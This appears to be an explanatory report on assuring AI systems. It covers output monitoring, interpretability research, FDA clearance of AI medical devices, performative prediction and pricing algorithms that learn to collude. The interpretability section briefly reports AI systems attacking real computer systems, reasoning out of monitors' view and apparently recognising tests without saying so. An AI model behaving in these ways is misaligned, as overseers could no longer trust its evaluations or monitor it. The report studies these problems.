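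### Is it enough to watch the outputs?

FMSB replies that a firm can compare a model's forecasts with what happened, which suggests that nobody needs to read a component as long as somebody watches what it does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) gives this view some support by describing how monitoring can catch mistakes and trigger automatic safeguards or human review. But it cautions that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are "poorly understood".

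The simplest monitor checks that each output is within a permitted range, like the limits trading firms place outside their models. Suppose the city allows green lights of between 7 and 60 seconds. In one light cycle out of 1,000, the learned component misses a cyclist, who waits three minutes longer than necessary. The monitor does not detect this because every green light is still within the permitted range. The extra wait averages 0.18 seconds per cycle, which no one watching the city's traffic statistics would notice.

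A better monitor would use a separate bicycle detector and raise an alarm after two minutes. This would probably work very well, but somebody would first have to think of cyclists, which is the kind of thing the engineer used to discover by reading the rule.

Monitoring can also detect an error without showing where it came from. The Post Office noticed that the cash in its branches didn't match the accounts, but it prosecuted people because it wrongly assumed the accounts were right.

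Watching a system's outputs is a good substitute for reading its rule when the right answer soon arrives from an independent source, as it does for a price forecast, but a poor one when nobody ever learns the right answer.

### Hazard or uncertainty

One can reasonably argue that opacity is not a hazard at all. If two controllers gave identical timings for every possible image, they would cause the same accidents tomorrow, even if people could read the rule in only one of them. The city would just be less sure how many accidents to expect from the opaque one.

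Wood and Rebera give an example that partly supports this. An opaque recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat, for reasons its users could not have predicted. A guard checks the video, sees no weapon, and nothing happens. If the same system directed an autonomous weapon, the error would be deadly. Much of the danger therefore comes from what the system is allowed to do.

But they also point out that users who don't know what mistakes a system makes can't restrict it to the situations where it works. And the two controllers would not stay identical for long. Suppose both have a flaw that injures one person a month on average. If engineers take two weeks to find and fix it in the readable controller and a year in the opaque one, the expected number of injuries is about 0.5 for the first and 12 for the second. Reviewers might also have removed the flaw from the readable controller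 before anyone installed it.

At any single moment, then, opacity only widens uncertainty about a system's risks, but over the system's lifetime it also slows repairs. The extra uncertainty matters too, because Kaplan and Garrick treated the likelihoods in a risk profile as statements of what people know. The opaque controller may still be the better choice for the city if it has far fewer flaws to begin with.

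### Sorting AI by whether engineers can assure it

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, offers a practical way to handle these differences. It concerns functional safety, the branch of engineering that makes protective systems work when people need them. The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology with existing functional safety standards.
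- Class II: existing standards don't fully cover it, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and methods for achieving them.
- Class III: existing standards don't cover it, and engineers can't identify enough such properties and methods either.

A small decision tree with readable thresholds could be in Class I, even though they come from data. The junction's camera model would be in Class II at best. So existing methods are enough for some learned components, but a company has to show that its own component is one of them.

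The report also considers how the AI is used, and its highest usage levels are for AI inside a safety function. At level C the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by triggering it more often. At level D the AI is separated enough that it cannot affect the safety function. For collisions between cars, the camera model would be at level C or D because the hardware prevents conflicting green lights. That hardware does not protect the stranded cyclist, so an engineer would have to consider that risk separately.

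The document is a technical report, so it contains no binding requirements. Its successor project, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

### How well can researchers read networks now?

A component could move into a better class if engineers learned to read it. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network does from its internal activity. In 2021 the ONR report distinguished understanding why a product acted from predicting what it would do, and judged neither feasible for most commercial AI. Researchers have made real progress since then, mostly on language models, but two leading groups have turned away from trying to explain whole networks.

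*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved first, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026 and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason is that Anthropic needs to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened, including attacks by AI systems on real computer systems. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more.

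One of the newer tools, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates a model's internal activity into sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe a set of internal numbers in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, but the descriptions still became more informative during training. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they helped auditors find cases where the model had apparently recognised a test without saying so, and the team checked these findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

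A readable explanation may also be wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. The title refers to a similar failure in brain scanning, where a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against serious alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

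The liveliest dispute in late 2026 is about single neurons, the small units whose outputs a network combines. Many researchers had concluded that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts. For example, one well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that these researchers misread the evidence. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as a single job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

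Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, though most of these represent something related to the fact.

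*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) raises an objection about quantity. The group measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token (a word or part of a word). The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure, and both sides could be right. If a person needed ten seconds to understand each neuron, 286,000 of them would take 33 days without sleep. AI agents could read them much faster, but someone would then have to check that the agents' descriptions are true.

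Reading part of the rule can still be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. If similar tools work on vision models, the city's engineer could look for neurons that respond to bicycles. Finding some would be reassuring, but the engineer would need pictures of cyclists in heavy rain to learn whether the neurons still respond in those conditions.

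## Medical devices that had AI added

A company that adds a learned component to a medical device in the United States usually has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as its predicate. The predicate may contain no AI. The company rarely has to prove from scratch that the device is safe. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In December 2025 the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,247 entries, and about 94% of them had come through 510(k), according to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026).

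### How a device counts as equivalent

As Stern (2022) explains in *The Regulation of Medical AI*, the FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need no application. Class III covers implants and life-sustaining devices, which typically need clinical studies. Nearly all AI devices are in Class II, where 510(k) is the normal route. A maker that can't find a suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, but must give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness without relying on an older device.

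A device passes the 510(k) test if it has the same intended use and the same technology as its predicate. If the technology differs, the device can still pass, provided that the difference doesn't raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness" and the maker shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

So the law allows that a new technique can do an old job without making it more dangerous, but the maker has to argue this for each device. The evidence can be limited, because 510(k) doesn't require a prospective test on patients. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the public summaries of 691 AI devices. Only six summaries reported a randomised trial, and only three reported patient outcomes. Among the summaries that gave the number of participants, the median was 300.

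A learned component also passes more easily if the FDA frames its questions broadly, because fewer of them then count as different. Suppose a neural network replaces a rule-based program that marks suspicious spots on X-rays. The FDA would ask of either one how many tumours it misses, so that question isn't new. But whether the program still works on images from a scanner that was missing from its training data is a much more pressing question for the network.

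Regulation changes more when a product's function changes. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, gives the example of software that transcribes a doctor's notes. The FDA probably wouldn't regulate this software, but could if it began to suggest diagnoses.

### A third of the predicates had no AI

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) examined all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 were authorised through the 510(k) pathway and 9 through De Novo. The researchers could identify the main predicate for 155 devices. Some devices shared a predicate, so there were 141 distinct predicates, of which 50 (35%) were not on the FDA's list of AI devices.

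The FDA says its list is incomplete, so some of the 50 may have contained AI. But the researchers looked back only one generation. A device with an AI predicate may have a "grandparent" without AI, so the share of devices that descend from conventional technology is probably higher than a third.

Lin and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate over such generations. Suppose each new device misses 5% more tumours than its predicate, say 10.5% instead of 10%. A study of 300 patients would almost never detect the difference. After ten generations, the miss rate would be about 1.6 times the original (1.05^10). In 2024 the median predicate was 2.2 years old, so ten generations would take about 22 years. Devices won't necessarily get worse, and competition may well make them better, but comparing each device only with the previous one wouldn't reliably show whether they were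 improving or getting worse.

The FDA also has to judge the evidence, and Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found that about 15 of the 40 staff in the agency's main unit for assessing medical AI had left after cuts in early 2025. A government spokesperson said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that the traditional approach is "not up to the task".

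### The TruDi navigation system

The same Reuters investigation describes the best-known case of a device that may have become more dangerous after its maker added AI. The device, TruDi, shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, when TruDi had been on the market for about three years, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the device would use machine learning and called this "a leap forward".

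In those three years, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, compared with at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after the change. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

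The two periods differ in length, so yearly rates are a fairer comparison:

| | Before AI (about 3 years) | After AI (about 4 years) | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 8, or 2.7 a year | At least 100, or 25 a year | 9.4 times |
| Reported injuries | 1, or 0.3 a year | At least 10, or 2.5 a year | 7.5 times |

If TruDi had become no worse and reporting habits had stayed the same, surgeons would have had to use it about 9.4 times as often to account for this many reports. Reuters published no figures on use. Use probably grew, because TruDi was new in the first period, but a ninefold rise would be large.

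Reporting may also have changed, so growth in use doesn't have to explain the whole rise in reports. If surgeons used TruDi three times as often and staff became three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold with no change in the device. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident. Publicity can prompt more reports, and the law firm Morgan & Morgan is advertising for TruDi patients as clients in *Dealing With a Botched Sinus Surgery?*.

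The injuries are weaker evidence than they appear in the table, because the earlier figure is based on a single case. If use, reporting and the true injury rate had all stayed level, there would be only about a 2% chance of at least 10 of the 11 injuries falling in the later period. But if yearly use had doubled, the chance would be about 15%, so the result would not be very surprising.

It is also unclear which part of TruDi failed. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports instead allege that TruDi misled surgeons about where their instruments were, and a navigation system has to track instruments with or without AI. The new software might have disturbed the tracking, or a surgeon might have trusted a path drawn on the wrong anatomy,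 but the fault could equally lie in a part that Acclarent never changed. FDA reports can't settle this, because they often lack detail and the agency redacts them to protect trade secrets. The agency also warns against using them alone to assign blame.

Both stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, sued in Texas. The same surgeon operated on Ralph in June 2022 and Fernihough in May 2023, and Acclarent paid that surgeon more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024. One plaintiff argues that TruDi was "arguably safer before" the AI changes. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order keeps the supporting material confidential.

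Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi, its AI and any injury. Both suits were ongoing in February 2026.

The two totals are a good reason to investigate whether AI made TruDi dangerous, but they could also differ because surgeons used the device more often. The companies could help distinguish these explanations by publishing the number of operations with each software version.

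### What the recall studies compare

Several teams have looked for a wider pattern in recalls. A US recall is any correction or removal of a device that breaks FDA rules, so it may be a software fix or a new label rather than a withdrawal.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records as of November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, and Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because investors push for faster launches. They want the FDA to require prospective testing, or to issue clearances that lapse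 if the maker doesn't supply confirming data.

Lee and colleagues' most quoted figure is that 43% of the recalls of AI devices came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. This figure describes how early the recalls came, not how many devices were recalled, though Reuters presented it as twice the recall rate. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 3.4% of AI devices had a recall in their first year.

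The comparison is also weak because AI devices are newer on average, so many of their late recalls haven't happened yet. It relies on an older study, Dubin, Simon and colleagues' *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (2021), which covers 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017. If every device had the same small chance of a recall each year, about half of the recalls found in a two-year follow-up would fall in the first year, compared with about a tenth in a ten-year follow-up.

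*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices from authorisation to August 2024 or to a recall, whichever came first. FDA records showed that 43 of the devices (4.8%) were recalled. Ren and colleagues calculated hazard ratios, which compare two groups' chances of a recall at any given moment. They used a Bayesian model, so each estimate has a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right.

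- Devices that combine software with hardware had a hazard ratio of 4.45 compared with standalone software (interval 1.92 to 10.66).
- Devices with reported problems in how people used them had a ratio of 3.33 (0.97 to 10.71).
- Radiology devices had a ratio of 1.52 (0.84 to 5.20).
- Devices whose records lacked information on clinical studies had a ratio of 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52).

Only the result for hardware is both large and fairly certain. Ren and colleagues emphasise the missing clinical information, but its interval includes 1, which is compatible with no effect. They counted a factor as relevant if it had at least an 80% probability of raising or lowering the hazard, which is a lenient standard.

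Neither study shows that clinical trials reliably prevent recalls. Dubin and colleagues found that devices approved through premarket approval, the strict route that normally requires trials, had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices. A pacemaker can fail in more serious ways than a thermometer, and doctors watch it more closely.

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues included a group of devices without AI, so their work can't show whether adding AI raised the risk. It may still help the FDA decide which AI devices need more scrutiny. The result for hardware suggests that many recalls have little to do with machine learning. Lin and colleagues list recalls of AI devices for a probe handle that might crack, a weak battery, and lubricating grease that left false marks on head scans.

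### A comparison with other software

Stern did compare AI devices with others. She searched the public summaries of devices that had gone through 510(k) for terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network", and counted problems in each device's first two years. These are her figures for devices that the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2020:

| | Devices with a recall | Recalls per device | Devices with an adverse event report |
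|---|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 5 of 126 (4.0%) | 0.111 | 7.1% |
| All software devices | 519 of 7,108 (7.3%) | 0.112 | 14.2% |
| All devices studied | 1,154 of 25,962 (4.4%) | 0.061 | 15.9% |

A smaller share of AI devices were recalled, but this is weak evidence that AI is safer than other software. Only five AI devices were recalled, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI group runs from about 1% to 9%, which includes the 7.3% for software in general. Those five also had nearly three recalls each on average, so the number of recalls per device (second column) was the same as for other software.

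The groups also differ in their mix of devices. In Stern's full sample, 93% of the AI devices were for radiology, compared with 43% of the software devices. A program that helps a radiologist read scans has fewer ways to hurt someone directly than a pump that delivers drugs. So her data show no sign that AI devices are worse than other software, but they can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

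AI devices and software-related devices also seem to be recalled for similar reasons. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) found that makers attributed 46% of AI device recalls to software, compared with 39% for software-related devices and 9% for 510(k) devices in general. Moving from hardware to software seems to have changed why devices fail far more than moving from ordinary software to AI. However, makers were still investigating the cause of 23% of the AI recalls.

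The law firm Epstein Becker Green used similar data to argue that AI devices did not need "any heightened level of review". Its analysis of reports to the FDA up to early 2024 found fewer reports about AI devices than about devices in general. Unlike most trade bodies that claim AI leaves risk unchanged, the firm gave figures. But it counted only devices with at least one report and had no data on how much the devices were used. It acknowledges that its numbers for AI devices were small.

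A more serious problem with counting reports is that some failures go unnoticed. A nurse will notice when a pump stops, but when a program overlooks a tumour, the patient goes home, and a doctor who finds the cancer two years later may never connect it with the software. A learned component could therefore fail more often than the part it replaced and still generate fewer reports. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied the reports on about 950 AI devices and judged the FDA's reporting system insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness.

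Reports can also overstate how often a device fails. Reuters found at least 16 reports that AI-assisted heart monitors from Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and said the device had missed only one event. It said some of the others involved confused users or display problems, but it did not fully explain each incident.

### Where AI improved the results

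Adding AI to those heart monitors may also have helped. They sit under a patient's skin and send an alert when they detect an abnormal rhythm. Medtronic says its deep-learning software greatly reduced false alerts while retaining the true ones. If so, doctors have fewer alerts to check and may take the remaining ones more seriously. Medtronic also acknowledges that the software can misclassify real abnormal rhythms or pauses. Removing thousands of false alarms can be worth an occasional miss, but it changes the risks, because a miss can leave a heart condition untreated while a false alarm wastes time.

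The best evidence of improvement comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. From 2021 to 2022, researchers assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is normal practice in much of Europe. In the other group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score, and one read the rest.

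With AI, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and the number of readings fell by 44%. False positives were about equally common. But finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published these results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

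| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, which was their aim, but it is less certain that it prevents interval cancers.

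MASAI is excellent evidence for a health service that wants to add AI to radiologists' work. It is less useful for testing the unchanged-risk claim, because its baseline was two radiologists rather than an older program. Many US clinics had used such programs, known as computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious spots using features that engineers had largely designed by hand. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 American mammograms that radiologists had read with this software to about 130,000 read without it. The radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, so it brought no visible benefit.

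The two results suggest that modern AI does this job better than the older software did, which counts against the argument that risk depends only on the task. The comparison is indirect, since the countries, the women and the way of working all differed. In MASAI the AI also decided whether a second radiologist would read the mammogram, which computer-aided detection in the US normally did not. If the AI gave a low score to a mammogram with cancer, the woman lost a second chance of a diagnosis. This new kind of failure did not make the overall results worse, presumably because the AI gave most cancers high scores and its marks helped the radiologists.

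### What a maker may change without new clearance

The discussion so far assumes that a device stays the same after clearance. This is a fair assumption for a locked algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input until its maker installs a new version. An algorithm that kept learning in the hospital would gradually diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. As a middle option, the maker can retrain the model and periodically release a new locked version.

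The 510(k) rules are poorly suited to updating AI models. Stern notes that a maker can't amend an existing clearance. A software change that significantly affects how a device works or performs needs a new submission, even if it makes a diagnosis more accurate. The FDA took a median of 151 days to clear AI devices through 510(k) in 2024. A maker that finds a flaw in its model may therefore delay fixing it if the improvement would be small.

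Congress created a way around this in 2022. A maker can now submit a predetermined change control plan together with its device, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the maker may carry out the changes in it without a new submission. The FDA's guidance asks for three things:

- a description of the planned changes, including whether they will be automatic and whether every hospital will get the same version
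- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect each other

For example, a company might sell software that flags bleeding on brain scans for a radiologist to check. Its plan could let the company retrain the model on scans from additional hospitals and release the new version if it still detects at least 92% of bleeds in a test. The changes have to stay within the device's intended use, so the company couldn't use the plan to make the software look for tumours as well, or send its findings straight to patients.

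Only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, and 15 of the 28 were for radiology. The count is based on public summaries, so it may have missed some plans.

A plan with a weak test can let a poor version through by luck. Suppose a retrained version detects 88% of bleeds overall, and the company tests it on 100 scans that each show one. The version has about a 14% chance of scoring at least 92% and passing. If the company tries five equally poor versions, each on a new set of 100 scans, the chance that at least one passes is more than 50%. The plan should therefore require a large test set, and either limit how many versions the company may try or make the test stricter with each attempt.

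Lawmakers did close one gap by requiring any other company that uses such a device as a predicate to compare its own device with the version that the FDA cleared, without any changes made later under the plan. This keeps the baseline from changing with each update, though every hospital may have stopped using the cleared version by then.

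## Adaptivity: when behaviour changes after approval

A hospital that installs a retrained version of a device at least knows that the version is new. Some systems learn while in use, so they change without a new release. Even a model that never changes can start to fail more often if the conditions in which it is used change. How much a hospital can still rely on an approval a year later depends on which kind of system the reviewers approved.

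### What an approval on day one still guarantees

A frozen model, like a locked algorithm in a medical device, stays exactly as the reviewers tested it. But its failure rate can still rise after approval, because that rate also depends on the inputs it receives. Suppose the camera model at the junction misses 1% of bicycles and 20% of electric scooters, which hardly appeared in its training data. While scooters make up 2% of riders, it misses about 1.4% of all riders. If scooters grow to 20% of riders, it misses 4.8%. The failure rate more than triples although the model hasn't changed. Tan and colleagues warn about this kind of change in inputs, which is called distribution shift. It can also affect hand-written rules. A controller with sensors that detect metal will do worse as more people ride carbon-fibre bicycles.

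When a model is retrained periodically, the version that reviewers tested is soon replaced. The procedure for collecting data, retraining and testing can stay in place, and the FDA accepts such a procedure in a predetermined change control plan. Even if average accuracy improves, a new version may fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. For example, if the old version missed six of 100 test cyclists and the new one misses five, those five may all be cyclists whom the old version detected. The vendor should therefore compare the two versions case by case.

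A continuously learning system changes with each interaction, so two copies of the same approved product will start to behave differently if they have different users. Reviewers can approve the system's starting state, the way it learns and any independent limit on its output, but they can't test its later behaviour, because that depends on interactions that haven't happened yet.

| | What stays as approved | What can change without a new approval |
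|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The output for any given input | How often difficult inputs occur |
| Periodically retrained model | The procedure for retraining and testing | Any output, with each release |
| Continuously learning system | The learning method and the independent limits | Any output within those limits, at any time |

### When a model changes its own data

Retraining is the usual remedy when the world has changed, but it may not work if the model caused the change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it thinks is likely to default, and the high rate makes a default more likely.

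Suppose that 10% of a certain group of borrowers would default even at the bank's lowest rate. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add *k* percentage points of actual defaults. The bank retrains its model every year on the latest defaults, so:

next estimate = 10 + *k* × last estimate

If *k* is 0.5 and the first estimate is 10%, the next ones are 15%, 17.5% and 18.75%, and they settle at 20%. If *k* is 1.1, they are 21%, 33.1% and 46.4%, and the formula grows without limit. (Real defaults can't exceed 100%, and the bank would presumably stop lending to the group long before then.)

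The case that settles is also worrying, since half of the defaults happen only because the bank acted on the model's predictions. Anyone who checks the model's accuracy will still find it excellent, because it predicts that 20% of the group will default and 20% do.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They write the model's settings as θ, and the data that people produce while the model is in use as *D*(θ). Each retraining chooses the settings that would have worked best on the data produced under the previous model:

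θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ), with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₜ)

Here *Z* is a single data point, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about it. Whether retraining settles depends on three numbers:

- ε is how strongly the data respond to the model. If the settings change by some distance, the data shift by at most ε times that distance.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best settings.
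- β is a cap on how fast the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the data change.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, which further retraining would not change. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, if the loss is squared error, β equals γ and ε equals *k*, so the condition is that *k* is below 1.

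When the data respond more strongly than this, retraining can fail to settle. The predictions can keep growing, as in the example, or swing back and forth. If a navigation app predicts a jam on one of two roads, and every driver then takes the other, the jam will form there. An app that retrained each day on the previous day's traffic would predict the jam on the wrong road every day.

The theorem usually does not apply to neural networks, because their loss lacks the curvature it requires. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three conditions fails. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that a single stable model may not exist when feedback is strong, and studies stability for a mixture of models instead. The bank could measure the feedback directly by offering its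 lowest rate to a few randomly chosen borrowers, whatever the model predicts.

Even before AI, a system's decisions could affect the data later used to update it. A bank's hand-made scorecard also pushed some borrowers into default, and analysts refitted the scorecard to the results every few years. Automatic retraining repeats this cycle faster, and people are less likely to notice it. A social media feed influences the clicks it learns from, because people can only click on posts it shows them, and it can learn from those clicks within hours.

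### Pricing programs that learn to avoid price wars

The loop becomes harder to predict when the data come from other learning systems. The best-studied case is pricing. An older pricing program might undercut the shop's cheapest rival by one cent but never charge less than cost plus 5%, and a manager who knew this rule could work out the price in any situation. A learning program instead receives a goal, such as long-run profit, and finds its prices by trial and error.

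Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two such programs in a simulated market. They sold slightly different products, and in every round each chose one of 15 prices at the same time as the other. They could not send messages, and each program's only information about demand was its own profits.

The programs used Q-learning, a simple method that stores its experience in a table. A program remembered both prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each situation, the table held an estimate of the long-run profit from each of the 15 prices, or 3,375 estimates in all. After each round, the program updated one of them:

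new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and the discount factor δ, usually 0.95, sets how much weight future profit gets. The programs chose prices at random at first, then gradually relied more on their tables. In the main experiment, a program still had a 67% chance of picking a random price after 100,000 rounds and about a 2% chance after a million.

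Economists compare the results with the competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price, and the monopoly price, at which the two firms together earn as much as possible. The programs consistently ended up with prices above the competitive level and captured 70% to 90% of the additional profit that a perfect cartel would have made. The share was 85% in the main experiment, and it fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

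High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly and were missing chances to undercut each other. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The lower prices that followed the original cut made it unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The programs had, in effect, learned to punish undercutting without being programmed to do so.

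When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A regulator who tested one of these programs against a new opponent and stopped early could therefore conclude that it priced fairly competitively.

### Margins at German petrol stations

The main field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software that its vendors describe as AI became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that after a station adopted the software, its margin (retail price minus wholesale price) rose only if it had local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

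Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, put the average effect of adoption at about 15% in their summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They put it at almost 40% in two- and three-station markets where every station adopted. If the software had only become better at predicting demand, stations without rivals should have benefited too.

An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), reports that in markets with two stations, margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the software, which fits gradual learning. Stations also became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The software may have had some benefit for drivers where stations had no competition, since the highest prices at those stations fell.

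A serious weakness of the study is that the researchers did not know which stations had bought the software. They inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day and faster responses to rivals. A station counted as an adopter if at least two such changes occurred within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, when the software arrived. But a shift in local competition could also lead a station to change its prices more often, and could affect its margin without any AI.

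Stations that adopt may also differ from those that don't. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that a headquarters doesn't base its decision on one station's circumstances. This helps unless a brand introduced a new pricing policy along with the software. The estimated increase in two-station markets where both adopted was 28% in Assad's 2020 working paper and 38% in the 2021 draft. In every version, the increase appeared only when both stations adopted.

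The baseline is a bigger problem for the unchanged-risk claim. The 2021 draft treats stations that had not adopted as having human price setters, although it also notes that firms have used pricing software for decades. The increase may therefore combine the effects of learning and plain automation, since a hand-written rule can also watch a station's rivals and respond within minutes. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices.

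### Do they learn fast enough to matter?

Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and 850,000 on average in one version. At one price change an hour, 850,000 rounds would take 97 years. Prices started to rise well before learning finished, and commercial software gets a head start by training on past sales. Still, critics could reasonably doubt that Q-learning explains what happened in Germany within a year or two.

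Newer methods can reach collusion faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used programs that store their experience in neural networks, so that the result of one price also informs their estimates for similar prices. They could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly prices. In 36% of simulations, the programs learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. The gap between theory and field evidence is therefore much narrower, though it remains.

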